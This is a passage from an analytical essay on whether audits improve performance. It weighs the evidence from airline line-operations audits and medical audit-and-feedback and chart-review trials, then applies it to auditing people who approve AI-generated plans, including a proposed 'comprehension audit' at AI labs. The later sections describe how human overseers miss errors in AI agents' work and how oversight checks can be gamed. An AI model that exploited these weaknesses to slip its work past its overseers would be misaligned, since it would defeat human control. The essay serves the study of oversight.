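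Some of the improvement in checklist use may have come from the checklists themselves. By 2000 Continental had shortened the normal checklists on its Boeing 737s, and the pilots complained about the change. A shorter checklist has fewer items to skip, so a drop in errors would still be a gain but would not show that crews had become more disciplined.

Being watched could also produce the pattern Gunther reported in 2003. The checklist errors that fell were the deliberate ones, which crews can most easily avoid in front of an observer. The same pattern would appear if training had persuaded pilots to stop taking shortcuts. Gunther thinks crews relax as they get used to audits. One of his slides places a second audit closer to normal behaviour than a first, but the slide is a sketch not based on measurements. If he is right, the 2000 audit caught more of the crews' usual errors than the 1996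 one did, and the true improvement was larger than the figures suggest.

Error trapping is even harder to interpret, because an observer usually can't tell that a pilot has noticed a mistake unless the pilot says or does something. Training pilots to speak up will make more of their catches visible, so some of the rise from 15 to 55 percent may come from pilots mentioning mistakes they would have noticed anyway.

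The error count also depends on who is observing. In 2000, Continental's pilots made 85 percent of the observations, and they logged more errors than the observers from the University of Texas. A different mix of observers in 1996 would by itself have changed the count. The Texas researchers were also still developing the method. One of them, Ashleigh Merritt, told the Seattle conference that the group had taken five audits over five years to work it out, and that its archive starts only in 2000.

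Airlines also tend to pick targets that looked bad in the first audit, and some of those looked bad by chance. Suppose an airline tracks 20 kinds of error, each of which truly occurs on 10 percent of flights, and observes 50 flights. The most frequent error in that sample will probably appear on about 18 percent of the flights. If the airline targets that error and its efforts have no effect, the next audit will probably still find it on only about 10 percent of flights, an apparent fall of more than 40 percent. Continental's fall in unstable approaches is too large for this to be the main explanation. ICAO's figures for checklist errors are weaker evidence of improvement. If they are percentages of flights, and half of the 100 flights in ICAO's account came from each audit, chance alone could explain a fall from 25 to 15 percent.

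Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Gunther worked on Continental's programme, and Klinect founded the company that sells audits. In its manual, ICAO thanks both men for their help, so the manual is not an independent check. The figures may still be right, and an outside team could make them much more convincing by recoding the narratives from both audits to a single standard.

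### Results from other airlines

IranAir carried out its first audit in 2009. As Darby recounts, observers recorded at least one crew error on 94 percent of flights and as many as 20 on a single flight. The airline revised procedures in some fleets and its policies on stable approaches and cockpit conversation. It also sent memos to the pilots of each fleet and changed its training courses. A second audit found improvement in every category of error, and the airline's staff presented the results in November 2011.

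Each audit covered at least ten flights per fleet. With such small samples, a few categories would normally get worse by chance even if pilots had improved overall. When every category improves, something probably affected them all at once. It may have been better training, but observers becoming less strict or crews becoming more careful in front of them would have had the same effect.

Air New Zealand's results were less favorable. In 1998 its observers recorded 78 errors on 91 flights, and 52 percent of the flights had at least one. The airline then introduced training in error management, a course for captains and new procedures for checking automation settings. In 2003 it observed 200 flights and found a very high error rate, although crews mismanaged very few of the errors. Poor handling of automation and weak leadership by captains were still problems.

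Errors were very common but few led to anything worse, so the results could be read as a failure or a success. Chris Kriechbaum, who presented them in Seattle, drew neither conclusion and reported that the method had changed significantly since 1998 and that comparisons were difficult. The same caution applies to Continental, whose first audit was even earlier. Air New Zealand had no flight-recorder programme that could have resolved the question.

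Other airlines have had trouble setting up a comparison between audits. Frontier observed only Boeings in 2002 and planned its next audit for 2005, when it expected to fly only Airbuses. Delta set 15 targets after observing 362 flights in 2000. It finished observing again in October 2004, days before the Seattle conference, which was too late to present results there.

The US Air Force uses LOSA to audit routine flights and other work such as maintenance. According to the Air Force Safety Center's *Line Operations Safety Audit*, an audit covers 200 to 300 flights or other activities, and the programme has produced over 500 recommendations in more than a decade. The center calls them "mishap-preventing" but gives no error or mishap rates from before and after the audits. The number of recommendations doesn't show how many units followed them or whether they helped.

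Very few comparisons have been published, although more than 70 airlines had used the method by 2013, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. If airlines with good results are more willing to publish them, the average effect is smaller than Continental's figures suggest. The LOSA Collaborative's *Continuous vs. Snapshot LOSA* bases its list of reported benefits on client feedback, which satisfied clients are probably the most likely to give.

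### What flight recorders could add

Flight-recorder data, which the FAA suggests using between audits, could resolve some of these doubts because monthly figures would show when an improvement began. If unstable approaches had already been falling for a year before the airline changed anything, those changes can't have caused the whole decline.

An airline could learn more about the effect of a change by introducing it in one fleet at a time. Suppose it brings in new approach rules on its 737s in January and on its 757s a year later. During that year, unstable approaches fall from 8 to 4 percent on the 737s and from 8 to 7 percent on the 757s. The one-point drop on the 757s must have some other cause, such as better weather, so the new rules probably account for about three of the four points on the 737s. Few airlines can retrain every fleet at once, so most would have to stagger the change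 anyway.

Recorder data support the claim that Continental's crews flew fewer unstable approaches, but they can't confirm the claims about checklists and error trapping.

Fewer unstable approaches also do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. All 152 unstable approaches in the Texas group's 2004 archive ended in a safe landing. Continental and IranAir reported on errors, not accident rates, and an effect on accidents is almost impossible to measure at a single airline. The airline in Klinect's Seattle talk had 2,600 departures a day, so at the worldwide accident rate for 2025 it would have about five accidents every four years. It would need about 40 years of records from before the first audit and another 40 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that LOSA had halved this rate.

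Researchers could pool data from many airlines instead, but airlines that volunteer for an audit probably care more about safety than those that don't, so they might have had fewer accidents even without one.

### Findings that nobody has to use

An airline can pay for an audit, read the report and change nothing, because the FAA doesn't monitor the programme. Klinect and colleagues leave the responsibility for change with the airline. They compare an audit to a cholesterol test, after which a patient may eat better or "do nothing and carry on as normal". ICAO warns that findings without follow-up will add to the "vast amounts of untapped data" that aviation already has.

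In Seattle, Klinect said the biggest obstacles to long-term success included senior managers who were unprepared for bad results, airlines that never told their pilots what the audit had found, and airlines that had no process for making changes. He did not say how many airlines had failed to use their findings. By then 21 airlines had taken part and only three had repeated an audit, though some of the other 18 had started too recently to be due for another.

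Cost is probably one reason airlines fail to act on an audit, since they have to pay for new training and manuals on top of the audit itself. Air New Zealand's managers approved its 2003 audit only ten days before it began, after intense financial scrutiny.

The pilots' association has some leverage, because the airline needs its signature before the next audit. A regulator would have more, but pilots may behave less naturally if they think the regulator is involved. Air New Zealand included a representative of its regulator in the 2003 audit and still recorded a very high error rate, so its crews can't have hidden everything.

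## What changed after chart review

The airlines that repeated a LOSA had no comparison group, so they can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the audit. Medicine has better evidence on a related question, whether clinicians change how they work after receiving a report on it. Researchers have tested this in hundreds of trials, choosing at random which clinicians would receive a report. In this method, called audit and feedback, someone measures what a clinician does over a period, such as how many diabetic patients had a kidney test, compares the result with a standard and sends it to the clinician.

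### The randomised trials

The largest collection is *Audit and feedback*, a Cochrane review of 292 trials that was overhauled in 2025 and covers evidence up to June 2020. (Cochrane is a non-profit network that pools medical research.) Most of the trials concerned doctors, and the most common subjects were prescribing and ordering tests. In 177 trials, researchers compared clinicians who got feedback with those who did not, using 558 measures of whether patients received the recommended care. The median gain was 2.7 percentage points. At least a quarter of the results showed no gain or a loss, while the best quarter showed gains of 8.6 points or more. The mean, which gives larger trials more weight, was 6.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.1 to 8.2.

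If 700 of a region's 1,000 diabetic patients would have had a kidney test anyway, feedback would add 27 tests at the median effect and 62 at the mean. That is a reasonable gain from a cheap report, but more than 200 patients would remain untested. Clinicians in more than half of the groups in these trials also received some teaching, which may account for some of the gain.

Ivers and Foy, in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (2025), report that the effects have grown slightly over the past decade. But in the Cochrane review, which Ivers also led, the median gain was higher in the 2012 edition (4.3 points across 140 trials) than in the update. The two medians may not be comparable, because the researchers extracted the data afresh for the update.

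Gains tended to be larger when clinicians started from a low level. They were also larger when the report covered the clinician's own work rather than a team's, compared it with that of top performers, and gave specific steps for improvement. It helped to involve a local colleague the clinician knew and to let clinicians discuss the results. Comparing clinicians with the average of all their peers made no clear difference. Gains were smaller when feedback was repeated, which surprised the researchers. Trial designers may plan repeated feedback for habits they expect to be hard to change. Most of these patterns come from comparing different trials rather than randomised groups, so other differences between the trials could explain them.

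Feedback may be less dependable when it aims to stop doctors from doing something. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six studies of feedback meant to reduce low-value care, such as unnecessary tests. The odds that a doctor provided such care fell by 18 percent, but the evidence was low-certainty. In a new setting, the likely effect ranged from roughly halving the odds to raising them by 40 percent.

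### Indicators and judgments

In many of these trials, the feedback consisted of measured indicators rather than a peer's judgment of whether the care was sound. The invented doctor who overlooked a rising creatinine would get an excellent report on kidney testing because he ordered every test. Ivers and Foy consider the method less suitable where nobody can write distinct, credible and measurable standards. A chart reviewer is often needed in those cases.

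Indicators can help reduce high-risk prescribing. In a trial that Ivers and Foy describe, 144 general practices in West Yorkshire received quarterly reports, educational visits and computerised help in finding the patients concerned, and high-risk prescribing fell from 7.2 to 5.2 percent. The same approach had no effect on diabetes control, which also depends on what patients do.

A Chinese trial in 25 hospitals came closer to peer review, because doctors had to give reasons for their decisions. It concerned antibiotics for children with upper respiratory infections, who seldom need them. At monthly meetings, the tenth of doctors who prescribed the most had to explain why they had not followed the guidelines. Within six months, the prescribing rate fell from 82 to 40 percent in the hospitals that held these meetings and from 75 to 70 percent in the others. After adjustment for differences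 between the groups, the estimated effect was 29 percentage points, several times Cochrane's average. The hospitals that held meetings also received guidelines and training, and their staff gave parents brief teaching, so the trial can't show how much of the fall came from the meetings.

When Ontario researchers assessed whole practices, they found that feedback had almost no effect. Between 1994 and 1996 they compared family doctors' charts with written criteria for 152 diagnoses and sent questionnaires to patients. They gave 27 doctors a general report, and another 29 the same report plus a personal education plan and a visit from a respected senior doctor. About a year later, average scores in the two groups had changed by between −1.9 and 2.3 points, and the extra help made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that feedback on everything at once gave doctors too little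 to act on.

Most of the doctors nevertheless believed they had improved. In the group that got only the report, 70 percent said it had led them to change their practice, as did 83 percent in the other group, but these claims were unrelated to changes in their scores. When different staff reread a sample of the first charts, their quality scores differed from the originals by an average of 10.9 points, several times more than any change in the trial, so the researchers threw out the original scores and used the new ones.

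### Fewer corrections in a year

A Scottish occupational health service had better results from peer review, though the study had no comparison group. The service's clinicians write reports for employers on whether staff are fit to work. For selected customers, a colleague read every report before it went out and could correct it or discuss it with the author. Lalloo, Demou and Macdonald (2015), in *Impact of peer review audit on occupational health report quality*, compared 215 reports from the first round in 2010 with 173 from autumn 2011. The share that needed no change or discussion rose from 71 to 86 percent.

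Most of the improvement was in minor problems. The share of reports that the reviewer corrected without consulting the author, typically for spelling and grammar, fell from about 19 to 8 percent. The share with more complex problems, such as failing to answer the employer's questions, fell from 9 to 6 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. Customer complaints fell from three in the year before peer review to none two years after it began, which is encouraging, but three is too few to establish a trend.

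The standard may also have changed. Eight of the ten authors were also reviewers, and they could have become more lenient as they got used to one another's style. When all eight separately scored the same ten reports, they agreed well on whether follow-up arrangements were clear (kappa 0.85), but hardly at all on whether the advice was balanced (0.11). An outside reader who scored reports from both years, without knowing which year each came from, could have shown whether the standard had changed.

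### Feet and footnotes

Staton, Kraemer and colleagues (2007), in *Peer chart audits*, asked whether doctors learn from reading one another's charts even without being told how they did. Residents (doctors in specialist training) at three clinics in North Carolina checked the records of one another's diabetic patients for a complete foot examination, which meant testing feeling, checking the pulses and looking at the skin. Diabetes can damage the nerves and blood vessels in the feet, and a patient who feels no pain may not notice an ulcer. Each resident read two to five charts in each of three audits between June 2003 and May 2004, and received no formal feedback.

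Complete examinations rose from 6 percent of 105 charts in the first audit to 24 percent of 100 in the last. The first audit could look back over a full year and the last over only eight months, which should have lowered the last figure. But there was no control group, and the residents also had a half-hour discussion of foot care, though Staton and colleagues doubt that it had much effect. They suspect that informal conversations between residents and faculty helped. Some residents had probably finished their training between the first audit and the last, so the charts partly reflect different doctors.

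The residents may have examined more feet, or they may have recorded more of the examinations they already did. Other figures in the study favour the second explanation. If residents had begun examining feet they previously ignored, they should have found more problems, unless those feet were healthy. But they recorded abnormalities in 35 percent of patients in the first audit and 33 percent in the last. Treatment or referral for foot problems went from 26 to 21 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study therefore shows a clear improvement in the notes but little evidence that patients' feet became healthier.

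Better notes still help the next doctor, who relies on them, but they are poor evidence of better care when the writer knows what the reviewer will look for. Ivers and Foy cite research in which specialists who perform endoscopies gamed their figures after receiving feedback, to appear to meet their targets. It is harder for doctors to improve a count of filled prescriptions by writing more in their notes, because a prescription is part of the treatment, not a description of it. The prescribing trials are therefore stronger evidence of a change in care than studies that count what doctors wrote.

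### After a licensing visit

Licensing bodies' assessments provide better evidence of how many doctors fall short than of whether the assessment helps them. In the first five years of random visits in Ontario, 15 percent of family doctors and general practitioners had serious deficiencies in their records or their care, compared with 2 percent of specialists. The college reassessed 56 doctors after 6 to 12 months, and 29 (52 percent) had made the improvements it recommended.

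Some doctors would do better the second time without changing anything, because the first assessor may have been unusually strict or drawn unrepresentative charts. Suppose 10 of 100 doctors are below standard, and assessors catch 80 percent of those 10 and wrongly fail 10 percent of the others. The first round fails 17 doctors, nine of them wrongly. If new assessors visit those 17 without knowing the first result, about 10 (57 percent) will pass, even if all 17 practise as before. Ontario's reassessors were checking for particular improvements, which is a stricter test, but the 52 percent still can't all count as the effect of the visit.

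Even intensive help may not work for doctors with severe problems. Five such doctors spent three years in a programme that combined chart review, peer review, group discussions and practice with simulated patients. One improved, one stayed the same and three got worse. Five people are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result is a reason not to assume that a doctor who completes retraining is now competent.

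British Columbia has data on many more doctors. *Risk Based Regulation in Quality Assurance* reports that 15 percent of 320 assessments in the year to February 2023 were poor, compared with 22 percent of the earlier ones. The fall is too large to be chance, but the college may have been assessing a different mix of doctors.

Doctors who had never had a peer review had 47 percent higher odds of a poor result, after the researchers adjusted for years since medical school and other differences. If 20 percent of previously reviewed doctors had a poor result, those odds would mean that about 27 percent of never-reviewed doctors did. The researchers interpret this as evidence that review has educational value, but acknowledge that it is a correlation.

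Other explanations give chart review less credit. Doctors who did badly in an earlier review may have retired, and those who remained may have learned what assessors like to see in a chart. The study also excluded assessments that formed part of an intervention soon after a poor result. This was sensible for building a risk score, but it removed some previously reviewed doctors who were especially likely to do badly again.

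A licensing body that selects doctors at random could get a much better answer, because the doctors it doesn't select are a fair comparison group. Suppose a college visits 1,700 of its 30,000 doctors, and 10 percent of doctors normally attract a complaint in the following year. If the visits cut that rate to 8 percent among the doctors visited, the college would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference. None of the Ontario or British Columbia results described here comes from such a comparison or includes patient outcomes.

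Evidence about patients is scarce elsewhere too. Reviewers for the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Healthcare examined 85 publications on peer review, one of which was a randomised trial. In another of the publications, a peer review team gave carotid artery surgeons their own complication and death rates alongside those of their hospitals. Deaths, strokes and costs fell over five years, but there is no way to tell how much they would have fallen anyway.

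Unlike the carotid study, a French trial had a control group. Researchers randomly assigned 40 surgical departments either to track their complications on charts, with regular feedback and team meetings, or to carry on as usual. Ivers and Foy report that the risk of a major adverse event in the departments using the charts fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the others. This is good evidence that feedback can help patients, although the surgeons were responding to complication counts rather than a colleague's opinion of their decisions.

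### What hospital leaders believe

Many hospitals don't know whether their peer review programmes work. In the 2009 survey by Edwards, about two-thirds of doctors in leadership roles thought it likely or very likely that their hospital's programme made a significant, continuing contribution to quality and safety. But about four in ten said the hospital didn't measure the programme's effectiveness. Given how little the Ontario doctors' claims matched their charts, these leaders' confidence is weak evidence that the programmes work.

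Edwards also scored each programme on features he considers good practice, such as looking for improvement rather than fault. Leaders of higher-scoring programmes believed more strongly in their programmes' effect, and the score accounted for 45 percent of the variation in that belief. But the same person usually described the programme and judged its effect, and an executive proud of the programme could easily have been generous on both. When two leaders from the same hospital answered separately, their scores had a reliability of only 0.61.

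Twenty hospitals could be identified in both this survey and a similar one in 2007. Neither their scores nor their leaders' belief in the programme had changed significantly. Edwards declares no conflict of interest, but his consultancy stands to gain if hospitals decide to redesign their peer review as he recommends.

### Who learns from a review?

Chart review could improve care in three ways. The doctor under review may learn from the feedback. The reviewer may learn by studying a colleague's work and noticing what their own notes leave out. Peer learning in radiology is meant to extend this effect to a whole department. And every doctor may take more care because their charts might be reviewed. In most of the studies, at least two of these could explain an improvement.

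| Evidence | Feedback to the doctor | Learning by reviewing | Expecting a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane's trials | Yes | Usually not | Possibly, if doctors knew of the measurement |
| Occupational health reports | Yes | Yes, for eight of ten authors | Yes, for every report |
| Residents' foot examinations | Informal at most | Yes | Yes, after the first audit |
| Ontario's reassessments | Yes | No | Yes, if doctors knew of the second visit |

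Cochrane's trials come closest to isolating the effect of feedback, because the comparison group received none. Lalloo and colleagues accept that any of several causes could explain their result, including that the writers knew a colleague would read the report. Staton and colleagues largely removed feedback, so their study is the best evidence here that people learn by reviewing. The evidence is still not very good, because residents who had just audited a colleague's charts could guess that a colleague would soon audit theirs. The Australian Commission's reviewers also found reports that people who serve on review panels improve their own practice, but no trial that could confirm this.

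Whether review improves care through feedback or through the prospect of being reviewed matters a great deal when only a small sample of doctors is reviewed. Ontario used to visit 2 to 3 percent of its doctors a year. If feedback improved the care of 3 percent by 6.2 points, the average across the province would rise by less than 0.2 points a year, and the gains would accumulate only if doctors kept their new habits. If the prospect of a visit improved every doctor's care by 1 point, the average would rise more than five times as much in the first year. But the occupational health service read every report in its scheme, so its results can't show how careful people are when the chance of a review is 3 percent. The service hoped eventually to check only a sample, which would have been a good opportunity to measure this.

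Staton and colleagues suggest adding a control group of residents who know about the measurement but don't audit anyone. A licensing body could go further in a province such as British Columbia, which has a database of filled prescriptions. It could write to a random half of its doctors to say that one in ten of them will be assessed next year, then compare the two halves' prescribing before the first visit. Any difference would come from expecting a review, because nobody would have had feedback yet. After the visits, it could measure the effect of feedback by comparing the doctors it assessed with the rest of those who got the letter. If it had more volunteer assessors than it needed, it could choose among them at random and see whether reviewing colleagues improved their own prescribing.

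## Designing an audit of people who approve AI-generated plans

AI now writes at least 75 percent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to company figures cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development. In this work, Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. This definition does not require the person to understand the result.

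Bodkin and colleagues also measured how closely people review public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by 183 percent. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of the 2024 rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. This is roughly what one would expect if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, since reviewers may now leave routine remarks to software. A colleague still reviewed about 80 percent of the changes without traces of AI, much as in 2024, so counting only those reviews would not have revealed the decline in comments per line.

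### How people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own check. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification themselves, then received advice from an AI system, some of it wrong. The public dropped their own answer for incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for the cadets. But the cadets did not seem more willing to accept correct advice. Auditors should therefore not treat a high rejection rate as a sign of understanding, because an approver who distrusts every plan will also reject the good ones.

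The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many approval systems also make refusing more work than approving, since signing takes one click and a refusal needs a written explanation.

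Approvers usually have to check something longer than a single answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps. Participants missed small but important errors in the log of the agent's actions. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

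In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied where such checking fails. They had 36 people use an AI agent to write short pieces of Python code, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic tests missed. For example, one piece of code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the total should have been zero.

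Participants fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 attempts, although they did more than the compulsory test in 65. In 23 attempts they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others their own test exposed the fault, but they didn't realise what it meant. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 attempts that left the fault in place.

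The 39 percent success rate is weak evidence about approvers in general, because it ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task, and one participant said they would have checked more if the work had been serious. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most experiments on the subject for using artificial tasks like these. Real work may also be harder on the approver. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep granting an agent permission stop paying attention to what they permit. They also argue, from earlier research on automation, that long use of such systems weakens the skills an overseer needs.

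An organisation should test human approval as it would any other safeguard. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, takes this approach, calling for direct evaluation of when human review happens, how well it works and how it fails.

### Watching, reading and asking

The duty manager who signed the plan to clean a town's reservoir could be examined by any method that airlines and medical bodies use. Each would give her employer different evidence.

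An observer could sit beside her while plans arrive and fill in a form like LOSA's. A threat might be a summary that leaves out a closed water main, and an error might be signing without opening the valve map. The observer would also see things that no record contains, such as the fourteen other plans in her queue or the contractor on the telephone asking whether he can start. These matter because an overseer needs enough control to act on a problem as well as the understanding to recognise it, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. If the contractor's crew is already draining the reservoir when the plan reaches her, she has very little control over the work, whether or not she signs.

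But an observer can't see an approver think. In the programming experiment, participants who fixed the hidden fault spent about 62 percent of the time not typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it, and eye movements did not reliably distinguish the two groups. An observer who mistook busy clicking for care would tend to praise the wrong people. Observation would probably also change an approver's behaviour more than a pilot's, since an approver can easily read more slowly while being watched.

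The reviewer can avoid this problem by reading the approval record afterwards, as long as the manager doesn't know in advance which records the reviewer will pick. The record shows how long the plan was open, what the manager asked and what she changed. Her written reasons for approving the plan are weaker evidence than a doctor's notes used to be, because she can ask the AI system that wrote the plan to write them too.

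The reviewer should draw many of the records from plans the approver signed without a question or a change. If the utility looks only at plans she rejected or plans that went wrong, it will learn almost nothing about her routine approvals. The reviewer can learn more from an approval if she had to record her own judgment before seeing the plan. For example, the system might first ask her how low the second reservoir can safely fall on a Saturday. If she answers 3.0 metres and then signs, without comment, a plan that takes it to 2.4 metres, she either learned something from the plan or deferred to it, and the reviewer can ask her which.

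Approvers could also record what they don't understand. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes that people who decide whether an advanced AI system is safe list each part of the safety argument they don't fully grasp and state whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they would have to resolve the gap, have good grounds for relying on someone else, or decline to decide. The duty manager might write that she doesn't know how the system forecast Saturday's demand and that the whole plan rests on the forecast. A reviewer could then check whether she asked anyone. But people can list only the gaps they notice, and a completed example in the same work includes the caveat that a well-built argument can make someone feel they understand before they do.

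In an interview, the manager would explain the plan without AI help, much as doctors explain their charts in chart-stimulated recall. Only the interview tests understanding directly, because an auditor can ask why valve 6 closes before valve 9 and what would happen if valve 6 stuck. Its main defect is that it takes place after the manager has signed the plan. A good answer doesn't show that she understood the plan when she signed it, since she may have first read it properly just before the interview.

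### The comprehension audit

Bodkin and colleagues have designed the most detailed version of such an interview, for companies that build the most advanced AI systems, where AI increasingly does the research. They audit a "contribution", a piece of research or development for which some person or team is accountable, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may include hundreds of separate agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it.

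The auditors, preferably outsiders who work inside the company for months, follow its projects and watch for signs of falling attention, such as more code with fewer review comments. They can audit only a limited number of contributions. They can choose some because they are important, new or suspicious, but should draw others at random to track trends. After reading the documents, they may decide that a contribution doesn't need a meeting and write a short report explaining why. They can't skip the meeting for contributions drawn at random, because dropping the ones that looked well understood would overstate the failure rate for the whole sample.

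With 17 random audits each quarter, the company has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure if 25 percent of all contributions would fail. If only 5 percent would fail, the chance is 58 percent. Bodkin and colleagues accept the lower chance because they mainly want to detect a general loss of understanding, and they would rely on warning signs to find rarer failures.

The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Contributors may use software to find and display their work but not to analyse it or compose answers. The auditors require contributors to understand some matters more deeply than others. The last column of the table below applies the same tiers to the reservoir plan.

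| Tier | What it covers in AI research | What it might cover in the reservoir plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how the work was done | Why the valves close in that order, how low the water may fall, what to do if a pump fails |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | Where the demand forecast came from and how far out it has been before |
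| Limited | The insides of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour | Why the AI system proposed this plan and not another |

The lowest tier keeps the audit feasible, since nobody can yet fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does. The team passes if, for every important question, at least one member can answer adequately. This suits research, where no one person knows everything. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) sets a somewhat higher standard. Members must also be able to find and combine what each of them knows and examine disagreements, and the group must keep this ability when people leave. If an approver signs alone, the organisation has to decide what she may leave to others. She could reasonably rely on an engineer's pressure calculation if she knows its assumptions and the engineer can explain the rest.

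The auditors can pass a team, pass it conditionally with a deadline for fixes, or fail it. One critical gap is enough to fail. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case, which an AI model drafted and they edited. A team has built a tool that trains many versions of a model, scores them and sends the best one to other teams. Colleagues reviewed every change, and all the automatic tests passed. The team leader explains the design well. When asked what happens to a training run that stops early, he says the tool leaves it out of the ranking, but the tool actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished version could win. The team fails because nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened.

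In a second case, an engineer admits that he never found the cause of a strange test result and can't justify discarding it. His team passes because he understands what was done and what remains unknown. The auditors treat his mistake as an error of scientific judgment and respond with recommendations. Separating errors of judgment from failures of understanding gives people a reason to admit ignorance, but real auditors may struggle to tell the two apart, since an engineer who can't justify discarding a result might never have understood what it meant.

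After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the contribution until the team has closed the gap and the auditors have verified it. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the unit also loses its authority to release anything, and the company withdraws affected releases and adds safeguards. A team can appeal to a review board, which should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting so that the team doesn't gain time to study. The pause stays in force during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work is on hold until it does.

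Several other rules make cramming harder. The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. Contributors must disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, and the auditors look for documents written during the work that show the contributors understood it. Rehearsed answers don't count, and the auditors ask follow-up questions to expose them. These rules should work for a six-week project, because nobody can master one overnight, but they work less well for a reservoir plan, which the duty manager could learn in an hour.

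Nobody has piloted the comprehension audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial of at least 22 audits over about three months, which would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time (about 45 per audit) and 150 hours of the company's. They would consider the grading clear enough if two auditors agreed on at least 90 percent of their ratings. As in chart review, raw agreement will be high whenever nearly everyone passes, so the trial should also report how often the auditors fault the same topic.

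### Checks without AI help

The comprehension audit builds on a more general proposal by Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that people who oversee AI must keep a minimum level of understanding, below which they can still approve things but can no longer govern them. They divide this understanding into three abilities: finding faults in what the AI produced, rebuilding its reasoning under time pressure, and recognising when to stop and call for help. Strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another, so an approver who can recite the whole plan but would never halt it falls below the minimum.

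Lin and colleagues want organisations to test these abilities periodically with the AI switched off. A programmer might walk through the code and explain what must always be true in it, or diagnose a planted bug. A doctor might review a patient's chart with planted errors. Lin and colleagues report no experiment and don't say how much understanding is enough, so each organisation would have to set its own pass mark.

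Planted errors test whether an approver understands a plan when she signs it, which a later interview can't do. Suppose an engineer swaps two valves in a plan so that it would cut off a hospital, and includes it in the duty manager's ordinary work. If the manager signs it, she didn't understand it, however well she might explain it afterwards. The engineer also knows the right answer, so the result doesn't depend on an auditor's opinion of how well the manager talks. The utility must make sure that nobody can carry out the false plan.

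A planted error tests only whether she notices that error. She might spot the swapped valves because the hospital's name caught her eye, and understand nothing else in the plan. If errors were planted often, she would also start looking for planted errors in particular. In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the drop may be partly luck. If the drop is real, failing a test will make her careful for about one plan.

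Feedback might have a longer effect. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden faults that participants fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. Their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice could explain the improvement. Suspicion could too, since one participant said the first results had made them expect a trap.

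### Should a failure stop the work?

A failed comprehension audit halts a release, whereas nothing an observer sees in a LOSA may be used against the crew. Bodkin and colleagues adopt part of the airlines' protection. They want failures to have no effect on discipline or performance reviews, and they run the meeting as a blameless inquiry. But the report goes to managers, who will know which team held up the release, and the team will know whose answer caused the delay.

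The best argument for the pause is that the work may be dangerous now. If nobody knows whether an unfinished model has been passed to other teams, it would be strange to record this in an anonymous report and let the tool keep running. A pause also gives the company a reason to act on the result, whereas an airline can pay for a LOSA and then change nothing.

The airlines' main argument against consequences, that fear leads to angel performance, is also weaker here, because the comprehension auditor chooses a piece of work after someone has approved it. A researcher who fears the audit can't tell which approval will be audited, so they have to understand all of them, which is what the company wants. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

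Fear can distort the interview even if it can't change the approval. A researcher who knows that "I don't know" may stop a release has a reason to bluff, coach colleagues, or prepare AI-written explanations for everything the team signs. Auditors would also feel pressure. If a failure delays a product worth billions, they may fail people only in the most shocking cases, as Edwards thinks hospital reviewers do with findings of substandard care. The failure rate would then fall even if people understood no more than before. Bodkin and colleagues recognise that auditors who depend on the company for income or access have a motive to find nothing, and would prefer that the company had no say in choosing auditors.

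If an audit finds dangerous work that nobody understands, stopping that work seems right. It is much less clear that the same audit can measure how common such work is, because everyone involved would have a reason to keep the number low.

### Two tracks

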